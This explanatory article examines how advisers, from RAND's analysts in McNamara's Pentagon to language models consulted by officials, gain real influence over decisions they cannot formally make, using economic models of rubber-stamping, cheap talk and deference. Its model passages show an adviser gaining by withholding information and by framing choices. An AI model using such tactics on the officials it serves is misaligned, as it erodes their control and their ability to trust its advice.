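# How advisory systems gain influence over government decisions without formal power

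## Background: from Cold War policy analysis to AI advisers

An advisory system is a person, office, model or machine that supplies analysis or recommendations to government decision-makers but has no legal power to decide. Examples include a finance ministry's forecasting model, a royal commission, and a chatbot that a civil servant consults. Formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, belongs to the minister, the president or the legislature. Some advisory systems have still greatly influenced what governments did.

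In the 1960s a group of civilian analysts joined the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, secretary of defense to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Several came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Their studies helped determine which missiles, bombers and ships the country bought, and how many. The case is unusually well documented because the analysts wrote down their reasoning and their many opponents wrote down their objections. Officials now also consult large language models, the software behind chatbots, at work. The analysts and the software differ in most respects, but neither has had any right to make the decisions.

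### RAND and the science of warfare

During the Second World War, mathematicians and scientists in Britain and the United States worked for the armed forces on practical questions, such as how to search for submarines or what pattern of bombing did most damage. This work, which came to be called operations research, suited problems where the equipment already existed and everybody agreed on the aim. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, wanted to keep such people after the war. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) traces RAND to Arnold's October 1945 meeting with a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three men from the Douglas Aircraft Company. By March 1946 Project RAND (short for "research and development") was at work as a division of Douglas, under a contract that promised "independent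 objective analyses".

Douglas sold aircraft to the same Air Force that its RAND division advised, and by 1948 the company's managers thought this apparent conflict of interest was hurting their chances of winning contracts. In May 1948 RAND became a separate non-profit organisation, helped by a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force still provided most of its money until 1962. RAND's staff, who included engineers, mathematicians, economists and psychologists, liked to describe it as a university without students.

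RAND and the Air Force depended on each other. In the early 1960s Congress pressed the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the Air Force's civilian head, tried to rein RAND in. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the only alternative to RAND's terms was to close it down. Zuckert's deputy gave way and renewed the old terms "with a gun at our head", as he put it in a report quoted by Hounshell.

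RAND's founders wanted to go beyond operations research and use systems analysis to build a complete science of air warfare. The analysts soon faced what they called the specification problem, which was deciding exactly what the calculation should maximise. Edwin Paxson led the first large attempt, a study of strategic bombing that his team finished just after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The team compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. They assumed a single strike, looked for the most damage per dollar, and arrived at a huge fleet of cheap bombers of Second World War type. The pilots who ran the Air Force wanted an advanced new aircraft and hated the result. A stronger objection was that Paxson's team had also ignored how little fissile material the country had for making bombs.

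A second big study, on air defence, was little more successful, and after 1951 RAND gave up on a general theory. Its analysts turned to narrower questions, such as whether missiles or bombers should carry nuclear weapons, or where to base the bombers. In Hounshell's account, these narrower studies established the reputation of both RAND and its method.

### A systems analysis, step by step

Systems analysis compares whole alternatives by their cost and by a stated measure of effectiveness. The RAND mathematician Edward Quade, who spent years explaining the method to outsiders, divided the work in *Military Systems Analysis* (1963) into formulating the problem, searching for data, building a model and exploring its consequences, and interpreting the results. *The Method of Applied Systems Analysis* (Findeisen and Quade, 1980), a draft chapter for an international handbook, provides a fuller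 vocabulary. An invented military example with easy numbers shows the steps better than the chapter's road safety example.

Suppose a defence secretary has $600 million and wants to be able to supply troops overseas in a crisis. Nobody can calculate with that objective as stated, so the analyst has to replace it with something measurable and picks tonnes of supplies landed by the thirtieth day.

The alternatives come next. The secretary could buy transport aircraft, buy cargo ships, or build a depot in advance in each of the three regions where planners expect trouble.

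Costs include everything the buyer must give up, including people who could have been doing other work. RAND's economists had learned to count these costs over a weapon's whole life. For example, an aircraft might cost $20 million to buy and $1.3 million a year to run for ten years. Because money due later counts for less than money due now, the analyst discounts the running costs at 5 per cent a year, which reduces them to about $10 million. The aircraft's total cost is then about $30 million. Calculated the same way, a ship costs $120 million and a depot $200 million, so the budget can buy 20 aircraft, 5 ships or 3 depots.

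The model links each alternative to its results, in this case with a few lines of arithmetic. Each aircraft carries 40 tonnes and lands every second day starting on day 1, so it makes five landings by day 10 and fifteen by day 30. A ship carries 6,000 tonnes, arrives on day 18 and cannot make a second trip within the month. A depot holds 5,000 tonnes that troops can use at once, provided the war is in its region.

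| What $600 million buys | Tonnes by day 10 | Tonnes by day 30 | Tonnes by day 10, in a region with no depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 aircraft | 4,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 ships | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 3 depots | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Real models could be long computer programs. Findeisen and Quade argue that they are worth the effort of building because intuition fails when many factors interact. Some crash barriers, for example, reduce road deaths but increase the number of accidents.

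The remaining choice is the criterion, the measure used to rank the alternatives. A common one is the best performance for a fixed cost. If performance is measured at day 30, the ships win easily, and the analysts recommend that the secretary buy five ships. If it is measured at day 10, the depots win. The aircraft win if the war breaks out somewhere the planners did not expect. The arithmetic behind all three recommendations is correct, so a secretary who checked every sum would find no error in any of them. Framing is the choice of question, alternatives, criterion and categories before any calculation, and in this example it determines the answer.

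A careful analyst knows this and repeats the analysis. Shown the table, the secretary might object that the ships land nothing for seventeen days and ask for a mixture of ships and aircraft. Twelve aircraft and two ships also cost $600 million, and they land 2,400 tonnes by day 10 and 19,200 by day 30. Findeisen and Quade treat this repetition as normal. They want the analyst and the decision-maker to talk constantly, partly because people often cannot fix their objectives until they have seen what is possible. They also concede that the lone decision-maker of the textbook hardly exists. The person who receives a study is usually one of several participants and uses it as evidence to persuade the others.

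*Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964) collects lectures that RAND gave mainly to people who would use analyses rather than produce them. The lectures' stated purpose was to point out the method's weaknesses and possible abuses as well as its effectiveness.

### McNamara's Pentagon

An adviser needs more than a good method to have influence. Alain Enthoven, a young economist, joined RAND in 1956. In *Oral History Transcript* (1968), Enthoven recalled thinking in 1959 that he and his colleagues were doing good studies on important problems, but that the studies seemed to end up unused in the files. He complained to his superior, Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department. Hitch suggested that he take a year's leave to see the Pentagon from inside, and Enthoven started work there in May 1960.

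Enthoven's one-year leave lasted nearly nine years. Kennedy won the presidency in November 1960 and chose McNamara, who had just become president of the Ford Motor Company, to run the Defense Department. McNamara made Hitch his comptroller, the official in charge of the budget, and Hitch telephoned Enthoven almost immediately.

McNamara became secretary of defense on 21 January 1961. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) Historical Office, he quickly concluded that the department's planning and budgeting had little to do with each other. Officers planned in terms of missions, units and weapons, while civilians budgeted for personnel, maintenance, procurement and construction. A secretary could not tell from either the plans or the budgets what the country was paying for nuclear deterrence, or what a little more or less of it would cost.

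Hitch's remedy was the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, or PPBS. He kept the old budget categories and added a programming step between planning and budgeting. In planning, officials estimated what the forces needed. In programming, they sorted forces and weapons into packages by mission and compared the possible packages by cost and effectiveness. In budgeting, they turned the outcome into a request for funds. From 1962, a Five-Year Defense Program carried the decisions forward, and anyone from the services to the secretary's own agencies could propose a change to it. President Johnson extended the system to civilian departments from 1965.

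Each year's planning began in spring, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent McNamara their recommendations on strategy and force size. He replied with tentative guidance, and the services submitted their proposals. Civilians in his office then grouped hundreds of items by mission, analysed them, and wrote up the results as Draft Presidential Memorandums. The chiefs could criticise these drafts in the autumn before McNamara revised them and took them to the president. The number of memorandums grew from three in 1961 to sixteen by 1968.

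An early one dealt with long-range nuclear forces. McNamara had given the Joint Chiefs the first chance to shape the programme, and in August 1961 they sent him a paper in which they disagreed about the right number of every major weapon. He asked them to reconsider, but they still disagreed. Late in September he instead circulated a paper by Hitch's analysts, which gave the single figures that the chiefs had not agreed on. The services wanted to spend $10 billion more than OSD proposed. The analysts calculated that the extra forces would destroy very few additional targets, and that the price of 45 more B-52 bombers would pay for 250 Minuteman missiles or six Polaris submarines with sixteen missiles each. McNamara went on refining the method, and eventually capped the force at 1,000 Minutemen, 630 B-52s and 41 Polaris submarines. The OSD Historical Office suggests that the chiefs had wasted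 perhaps their best chance to show that they could look beyond the interests of their own services.

Systems Analysis was then a directorate under the comptroller, Hitch. When Hitch left in 1965, McNamara worried that later comptrollers would be accountants who had no time for strategy. Enthoven writes in *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* (2019) that McNamara also wanted the analysts to report directly to him. McNamara therefore gave them their own office, headed by Enthoven as an assistant secretary of defense. The Senate confirmed Enthoven in July 1965, and McNamara set out the duties of the post in a directive that September.

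The systems analysis office was to devise measures of cost and effectiveness, present the full implications of alternative programmes, and review the quantities the services said they needed, from total manpower down to bombs and torpedoes. Enthoven soon extended its work from how many weapons to buy to which ones to develop. In late 1967, McNamara introduced a new kind of paper for weapons under development, and the assistant secretary for systems analysis almost always had to clear it.

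The office could not give orders to the Navy or the Air Force. In May 1968, Enthoven told the Armed Services Committee of the House of Representatives, whose members were angry about limits on nuclear submarines, that he only submitted recommendations and that the secretary had the power to decide. This was a correct description of his formal authority, but it did not reassure the committee. Representative Porter Hardy said that Enthoven was "the most dangerous man we have in Government today" if, as Hardy had heard, the analyses contained no significant military input.

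Enthoven left in January 1969, when Richard Nixon became president. The new secretary, Melvin Laird, had criticised McNamara's management while in Congress. According to the OSD Historical Office's *Melvin R. Laird*, he brought back budget ceilings for each service, let the services plan their own forces within them, and stopped the systems analysis office from initiating plans. PPBS survived in a revised form, but the office could now only evaluate and review what the services proposed, which delighted the admirals and generals. The office kept its legal powers, which had never included making decisions, but it could no longer draft the first proposals.

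### Language models as advisers

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to write text in response to requests. An official can ask it to explain an unfamiliar subject, summarize a long report in a page, or draft a letter or briefing. Offices have long given this work to junior staff.

Figures for 2026 show that AI use in government is common but patchy. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan 2026) reports on a survey of 130 public-sector staff in Scotland by the magazine Futurescot. AI tools were in everyday use, yet respondents rated their trust in them at an average of 4.5 out of 10, and many doubted that senior leaders had worked out what the tools were for. American figures seem to show less use. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake 2026) gives results from more than 106,000 questionnaires that public workers filled in before taking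 a course with InnovateUS, a training programme. Of these respondents, 51 per cent had never used generative AI, which produces text or images, and 19 per cent of those non-users did not know whether their employer allowed it.

Neither number is a good estimate for officials as a whole. The magazine surveyed only 130 people, and the American figure probably overstates how many have never tried these tools, because people who already use them with confidence have less reason to sign up for training. In August, *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies* (Breeden, 2026) still described government leaders as testing ways to introduce uses that were already ordinary in other workplaces. The number of users is also a poor guide to influence. One adviser who relies on a model for the paper a minister reads may matter more than a thousand clerks who use it to tidy their emails.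 This makes the Scottish result more interesting, since it suggests that people will work with an adviser every day without trusting it much.

Most of these uses come close to what writers on AI safety call an oracle, an AI system designed to answer questions and take no other action in the world. An agent pursues a goal someone gives it through a series of steps, using whatever tools it has, which may include sending messages, changing files, running programs or spending money. If an official asks which of three suppliers is cheapest, an oracle names one, while an agent with access to the purchasing system can also place the order. The same language model can serve in either role, depending on what the software around it lets it do, so a department that connects its chatbot to the mail server has begun to turn an oracle into an agent.

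Some researchers have hoped that an AI that only answers questions would not acquire power, but others dispute this. Enthoven made a similar defence of his office before the House committee, saying that it supplied answers and somebody else acted on them. Unlike a chatbot in a browser window, his analysts could choose their own questions, at least until Laird stopped them, and they could argue in meetings and telephone their allies. But nobody on the committee thought that it mattered only who signed the orders. They suspected that the office had real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, whoever had the formal right to make them. If they were right, the same suspicion can apply to any advisory system, including software.

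## Influence without authority: how an adviser can decide what others sign

The congressmen who suspected Enthoven's office of running the Pentagon had an old worry. In his classic account of bureaucracy, written early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described the political master as an amateur facing trained officials. The master can overrule any of them, but he usually lacks their knowledge of the files and figures.

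Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, compared a fully developed administration with a machine competing against hand production. It works faster and more precisely, and is often cheaper for complicated tasks. Officials specialise and improve with practice, so a ruler who wants the work done well comes to need them. Weber listed strict subordination among the strengths of bureaucracy, and thought officials' power came from doubtful cases rather than disobedience. Officials justify what they do by "reasons of state", an ideal he thought so vague that the bureaucracy's own interest in power always decided such cases.

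Weber's "always" is a strong claim, and he offered no way to check it. Anyone who wants to know whether an adviser changed a decision has to ask what would have been decided without the advice.

### A definition that can be tested

An adviser's influence over a set of decisions is the share of them that would have come out differently if the advice had been different. This differs from how often people follow the advice. Suppose a minister agrees with her adviser in 95 cases out of 100, but had already made up her mind in 90 of those 95. His influence is 5 per cent. Another minister accepts only half of her adviser's recommendations, but has no view of her own on that half. Her adviser's influence is 50 per cent.

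An experiment could in principle measure how often advice determines an official's decision. Researchers could give a hundred officials a file with advice to approve a project, and another hundred the same file with advice to reject it. If 70 of the first group and 30 of the second approve, the advice determined the decision for about 40 in every hundred officials, assuming it pushed no one toward the opposite decision.

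A government makes each decision only once, so any comparison must be with an imagined alternative, and the choice of alternative matters. If Hitch's analysts had sent McNamara nothing in September 1961, he would still have had the Joint Chiefs' divided paper on nuclear forces. If they had sent him a case for more bombers, he might have bought more. The comparisons below assume a different recommendation from the same adviser, unless they mention another alternative. The measure also counts every decision equally, but an adviser who determines the number of missiles has more influence over a government than one who determines forty purchases of office furniture. Using the measure therefore requires some judgement about which decisions matter.

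Persuasion is one route to influence. The adviser gives reasons, the minister follows them, and afterwards she could defend the decision without him. Economists sometimes use the word more narrowly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper on when advisers tell the truth, uses "persuasion" for situations where the listener can verify what she hears, so the adviser can hide facts but cannot invent them. Delegation differs from influence because the minister gives away the right to decide and can no longer overrule whoever holds it. Coercion works by attaching bad consequences to refusal. When RAND's president told the Air Force to accept RAND's terms or close RAND down, he was pressuring a customer rather than presenting analysis.

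The remaining puzzle is why a sensible minister would repeatedly sign what an adviser wrote when she has the right to refuse, nobody threatens her, and she has not followed the reasoning.

### Why a minister stops checking

The economists Aghion and Tirole modeled this situation mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), starting from Weber's ideas. In their model, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she lets it stand when he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

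In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (here a minister) and an agent (her adviser) face several possible projects that look identical until somebody studies them. Some would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick blindly. The adviser learns everything about all the projects with probability *e*, and otherwise learns nothing. The minister can study them too, and learns everything with probability *E*, but raising *E* takes her time and effort. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he proposes. If both fail, no project goes ahead. If only he succeeds, she approves his favourite, because it is worth something to her on average and a blind pick might be a disaster. Aghion and Tirole call this approval rubber-stamping, and say that in this case the adviser has real authority without formal authority.

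Some numbers show how this works. Let the minister's best project be worth 1 to her and the adviser's favourite 0.8 on average, and let studying with probability *E* cost her *E*²/2. Her expected gain is then

*E* + (1 − *E*) × 0.8*e* − *E*²/2.

Let *E* be the probability that the official learns the answer herself, and *e* the probability that the adviser knows it. She gets 1 if she learns the answer, and an average of 0.8*e* if she relies on the adviser. The benefit of a little more study, per unit increase in *E*, is therefore 1 − 0.8*e*. The extra effort required, measured in the same units, equals *E*. She stops studying when the two are equal, at *E* = 1 − 0.8*e*. The adviser decides the outcome when he knows the answer and she does not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

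| Chance that the adviser is informed (*e*) | Chance that the minister is informed (*E*) | Decisions the adviser settles | Cases where nothing happens | Minister's gain, after the cost of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 20% | 20% | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 51% | 13% | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 72% | 4% | 0.79 |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the adviser becomes almost twice as likely to know the answer, but he settles more than three times as many decisions. This is because he has an answer more often and the minister looks for her own less often, and the two effects multiply. Nobody has tricked the minister. She is better off in each row than in the one above it, so she would have to make herself worse off to keep control.

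The adviser settles many more decisions than the minister would regret. In a simple version of the model, the two prefer the same project with some fixed probability, and when they differ, his favourite is worth nothing to her. If that probability is 0.8, then of the 72 decisions in a hundred that he settles, she would have chosen the same project in about 58 if she had known what he knew, and a different one in the other 14. In the top row, he settles 20 decisions and she would have regretted 4. Critics who say the adviser decides nearly everything and critics who say he rarely does any damage can therefore both be right. The minister can't tell which 14 decisions she would regret without doing the study that she has just given up.

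The formula for *E* follows from Aghion and Tirole's condition for how hard the principal works. But the table fixes the adviser's knowledge, *e*, whereas in their model the adviser chooses how hard to work. He works harder the less the principal interferes, because he gains little from finding a good project if she is going to overrule him. A principal with too many subordinates to supervise therefore loses control, but because they can believe she will leave them alone, they show more initiative. In the version of the model where she chooses how many people to supervise, she always does best by taking on somewhat too many. A fixed *e* probably suits software better, since a chatbot's answer does not get worse because the official intends to check it.

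McNamara's Pentagon is a clear example of overload, since one secretary had to approve forces that his analysts had assembled from hundreds of items. Aghion and Tirole also show that urgency shifts real authority downwards. If delay is harmful, the principal cuts her own investigation short, and if she trusts the adviser enough, she does not begin one. They observe that company directors who take no interest until the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. An adviser with a proposal that his superior would dislike might therefore want to submit it late, although an alert superior would treat lateness as a warning.

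An adviser can also gain by withholding information from the minister. Suppose he knows something that would make her own study easier. If she learns the answer, he gets her favourite project, which is worth, say, 0.8 times as much to him as his own favourite. If she stays ignorant, he gets his own favourite with probability *e*. He therefore gains by helping her when *e* = 0.5, but does better by keeping quiet when *e* = 0.95. The more an adviser could teach the minister, the less reason he has to do so, unless their aims are very close.

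Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out a good deal. In the model, an informed adviser is never wrong, and an uninformed one admits his ignorance because a blind recommendation could hurt him too. A bad project does not hurt a chatbot, which may answer even when it is uninformed. The principal in the model also knows how reliable her adviser is and how far their aims agree, whereas the officials in the Scottish survey had to judge their AI tools by impression. The model also takes the list of projects as given. In the Pentagon somebody had to draw up the list, and that person had power over the outcome even when the secretary studied every item. Whether the minister can reasonably rely on an adviser she cannot check is a separate question, about deference.

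Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that an AI system's output can diverge from a government's aims even if the system has no motive, because its training data are skewed or its objective is badly specified. They also ran a survey experiment in Britain, in which people read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services with either humans or AI doing the work. When the descriptions stressed the efficiency gains from AI, trust in government rose but people's sense of control fell. This is only an indirect test, since the experiment dealt with handing over tasks and the respondents were citizens rather than ministers. Still, the result resembles the pattern in the table, where the principal benefits while losing control.

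### Why differing aims make advice vague

Aghion and Tirole's minister approves a project or picks another one. Many decisions instead concern an amount, which lets an adviser exaggerate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard treatment of this problem. In its model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when no message in itself leaves the sender worse off and the receiver cannot verify what it says.

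Suppose the right sum to spend on flood defences lies between zero and £100 million, and every figure in that range is equally likely. The minister wants to spend exactly the right sum. Her adviser knows what it is but always wants to spend £10 million more, and she knows this. Each one's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference between the sum spent and the sum they want.

If she believed his figures, he would add £10 million to each. She would then subtract £10 million, so he would have to add £20 million, and his exact figures would soon carry no information. But he can still honestly tell her whether the need is "low" (below £30 million) or "high" (above it). She then chooses the middle of that range, which is £15 million for "low" and £65 million for "high".

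He has no reason to lie. If the right sum is exactly 30, he wants her to spend 40, which is 25 away from both of her possible responses, 15 and 65, so he doesn't care which message he sends. If the right sum is 20, he wants her to spend 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he truthfully reports "low". This works only if the cut is well below the middle. With a cut at 50, she would spend 25 or 75, and an adviser who knew that the right sum was 45 would want 55 and would falsely report "high".

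*Strategic Information Transmission* (Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji 1992), a guide to computing such cases, gives the general rule for this example. On a scale from 0 to 1, with bias *b*, each cut point equals twice the one before it, minus the one before that, plus 4*b*. With *b* = 0.1 and a single cut *a*, this gives 1 = 2*a* + 0.4, so *a* = 0.3. A third message is impossible because the first cut would have to fall below zero. According to the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017), *p* messages can work only if 1/*p* is greater than 2*b*(*p* − 1), which leads to the same limit. With *b* = 0.1, two messages meet this condition because 0.5 is greater than 0.2, but three do not because 1/3 (about 0.33) is less than 0.4.

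Halving the bias to £5 million allows three messages, with cuts at about £13 million and £47 million. At a bias of £25 million or more, the adviser can't say anything useful. Sobel and Crawford prove more generally that the sender reports only which interval the truth lies in, and that under certain further assumptions the receiver does better as their preferences get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but corrected it and confirmed the theorem.

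On the counterfactual definition, this adviser's influence is total. Whichever message he sends, the other would have moved spending by £50 million. Yet he doesn't raise spending on average. The minister spends £15 million in three cases out of ten and £65 million in the other seven, which averages £50 million, the same as she would have spent with no advice. Instead, his bias reduces the precision of her decisions. Her typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is about £29 million with no advice and about £18 million with his two messages. If she let him decide, she would overspend by £10 million every time, a smaller miss than either. A minister who insists on keeping the decision can therefore do worse by her own standard than one who lets the adviser decide.

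This depends on the minister knowing about the adviser's bias. A minister who took his exact figures at face value would overspend by £10 million every time and believe she was well advised. An official who consults a chatbot is closer to the second minister's position, since few users know which way its answers are biased, or whether they are biased towards the user.

### The bomber bases

RAND's study of strategic air bases is a good test of the definition because an adviser seems, at first sight, to have changed what a whole air force did. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) gives the sequence of events. In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the planners at Air Force headquarters, put questions to RAND. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, had the work sped up in 1952. RAND issued a summary in March 1953 and gave briefings throughout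 the Air Staff and at various commands. The full report, R-266, followed in April 1954. Albert Wohlstetter led the small team that wrote it.

Planners had reason to want bases near the targets. The Air Force's main bomber, the B-47, could fly only about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, and bases in the United States were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry. The team started from a plan that had about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions. Most would stay in the United States in peacetime and move to about 70 overseas bases when war broke out.

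In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered each base's distance from its targets, the best routes through Soviet defences, the cost of supply, and the base's distance from the places where a Soviet attack on it could start. They compared the alternatives in a war where both sides used nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union attacked the bombers while they were operating. This changed the question from where the Air Force could most conveniently put its bombers to how much striking power would survive. Bases close to their targets were also close to the enemy, and under the old plan they expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground.

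The team compared four systems. Bombers could fight from forward bases overseas or from overseas bases further back. They could also stay based in the United States and refuel either in the air or on the ground overseas. The team found both kinds of overseas operating base too vulnerable. Refuelling in the air made the bombers safer, but it cost so much that the same budget would buy far less striking power. The team preferred to base the bombers in the United States and use overseas bases only for refuelling, so that aircraft would spend very little time where the Soviet Union could easily hit them.

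It is unclear whether the Air Force would have acted differently if Wohlstetter had recommended something else. By the time R-266 appeared, recent Air Force programmes had adopted refuelling bases for some of the medium bombers, which is consistent with the previous year's briefings having worked. But Wohlstetter and his colleagues attributed the changes in the old plan to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons, which the generals could read about without RAND. They also mentioned that the Air Force's method for its heavy bombers already resembled the one they recommended.

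The warning about vulnerability had other sources. A separate RAND team reached the same conclusion about the bases in the United States. The Air Force's Air Defense Command had completed a study in February 1953, which RAND later listed among those that found a feasible attack on the bombers would be devastating. If Wohlstetter's team hadn't warned of the problem, somebody else probably would have. The team's influence is more plausible for the remedy, especially its extension to the B-47s, than for the discovery of the problem. RAND's reputation from such studies is evidence that people at the time believed it had influence, but it doesn't show how many bombers would otherwise have gone overseas.

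The sequel, R-290, shows how much of RAND's advice the Air Force had still not taken. In September 1956 RAND reported that even the improved force then planned could be destroyed on the ground, by bombers and later by missiles. Its warning system had large holes and its crews reacted too slowly. RAND recommended some fifty measures, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. The Air Force already planned most of these kinds of improvement, but RAND judged that it planned too little of each. Some of the problems were new, because the Soviet Union had since tested much larger bombs. Still, RAND found that the Air Force gave too little attention to protecting its bombers. That would be unlikely if the Air Force had simply approved everything RAND proposed.

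### The tariff formula

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced new tariffs on most of America's trading partners, at rates that differed widely between countries and were very high for some poor ones. Outsiders soon worked out the formula. The administration had divided the US goods deficit with each country by US imports of goods from that country and halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10 per cent. A country that sold the United States $100 million of goods and bought $40 million of American goods would face a tariff of 30 per cent. People then found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, and many concluded that somebody in the administration had asked one.

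*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaigning group based in Germany and Switzerland, treats the case as an extreme example and calls it "admittedly unprovable". That is right. By the definition of influence, a chatbot influenced the tariffs only if someone involved consulted it before the decision and a different answer would have led to different rates. The match between the formulas does not establish either condition.

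The agreement among the chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks. If several different programs give the same simple formula, it may be the obvious one, and a hurried official with a spreadsheet could have found it too. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot would suggest it nine times in ten and such an official four times in ten. The match would then slightly more than double the odds that the formula came from a chatbot rather than the official. Someone who had put the chance of a chatbot source at one in ten should raise it to about one in five.

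Even a record of the conversation would not fully answer the question. The chatbots warned that the formula was very simplistic and carried risks. If an official copied the formula and dropped the warnings, only part of the advice affected the rates. And a president determined to impose high tariffs would have imposed them under some other formula, so a chatbot could at most have decided each country's rate.

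Timing can sometimes rule out an adviser's influence on a decision. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said he tried an AI tool on a pension measure and was astonished by what it offered, down to specific wording. By his account, the government had already decided on the measure, so the tool may have affected the text but not the choice to legislate.

Most cases are harder to judge because nobody outside government can see what officials asked. *New Scientist* obtained the seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including one asking for the definition of digital inclusion. The British government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious". In Germany, the digital minister Karsten Wildberger told *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day. He gives them loose thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three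 more ideas, reflects, and usually repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts he had written in his official capacity, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that capacity.

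## Deference: when officials should follow an adviser they cannot check

People follow doctors, pilots and structural engineers without understanding their reasons, and mostly benefit. A minister who has stopped checking her adviser may therefore be acting sensibly. With an AI system, that depends on how often it is right about the kind of question she has asked and whether she can tell when it is wrong.

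### What counts as deference

Deference means adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser reached it, not because one has followed the reasons. From outside, it can look like several other things. Suppose a health minister must decide which of two hospitals keeps its emergency department. A language model recommends the northern one, and she keeps that one. To judge whether she deferred, an observer would also need to know what she would have done if the model had recommended the southern one.

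Whether the minister deferred to the model depends on what she would have done if it had recommended keeping the southern hospital instead of the northern one. If she would have followed that advice, she deferred. If she would have rejected it because she had studied the travel times and staffing figures and found that they favoured the north, she agreed with the model but did not defer to it. If she would have ignored it and asked somebody else because she had promised the north its hospital a month earlier, she was using the model as political cover, and it had no influence on her choice, however often she cited it in parliament.

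Automation bias is harder to separate from deference, because the biased official also does what the machine recommends. The difference is whether something in the case called for a check. Suppose the model's summary listed no intensive care beds at the southern hospital, but the minister had opened an intensive care ward there the previous spring. Following the recommendation anyway would be automation bias. If nothing looked suspicious and she had no way to test the figures, following it could have been reasonable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, describes how earlier research divided automation bias errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

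*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on language models more than their abilities warrant, which makes it a mistake by definition. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use a more neutral term, delegation, for adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in a decision that matters, with little checking or independent thought. Their definition excludes asking a chatbot for background information. It also excludes the legal transfer of a decision, which is the older meaning of the word.

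### The argument for always following

The case for full deference is short:

1. On questions of this kind, the system is right more often than the official.
2. In any particular case, the official cannot tell whether the system has made a mistake.
3. So whenever she overrides it, she lowers her chance of being right.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls this the track-record argument and credits it to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who were writing about human authorities. The argument also rules out compromise, as a numerical example shows.

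Suppose an official and an advisory system answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The system is right 90 times, the official is right 70 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree 34 times, and the system will be right in 27 of those disagreements and the official in 7. If she keeps her own answer every time they disagree, she ends up with 70 right answers. If she keeps it half the time, she gets 80, and she gets 90 only if she always defers to the system.

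When there are only two options, an override is right exactly when the system is wrong. Overriding the system in a group of cases therefore improves accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of them. The system is still right in 79 per cent of the cases the official would dispute, so she needs a better reason to override it than a feeling that its answer is wrong.

Recent news might be enough reason to override the system. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 cases the official has heard about something that happened after the system's data ended, and that the system is right in only 4 of those 10. If she overrides it in all 10, her total rises from 90 right answers to 92. If she instead overrides it in 10 cases where she merely disagrees, and it is right in 8 of them, her total falls to 84.

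The arithmetic simplifies the number of options. If there are five possible sites for a reactor, the system might pick the best one only 40 per cent of the time, but the official should still follow it if her own favourite is best only 25 per cent of the time. The arithmetic also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the system recommends an air strike and is right in nine such cases out of ten, but a wrongful strike is twenty times as bad as a wrongful decision to hold back. The expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 from striking and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from holding back, so she should hold back even though the system is probably right.

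### Objections to full deference

The claim that a system is right more often than an official usually rests on its record, which consists mostly of routine cases. Suppose a system gets 95 per cent of routine questions right and 40 per cent of rare ones, and 5 questions in 100 are rare. Its overall record is about 92 per cent. An official who gets 60 per cent of the rare questions right should override the system on those, but she cannot tell this from its overall record.

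Trust earned on one kind of task can also extend to others. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that if machines become more accurate on tactical and operational questions, their recommendations will carry more weight elsewhere in national security. The study notes that off-the-shelf models give highly variable answers to national security questions.

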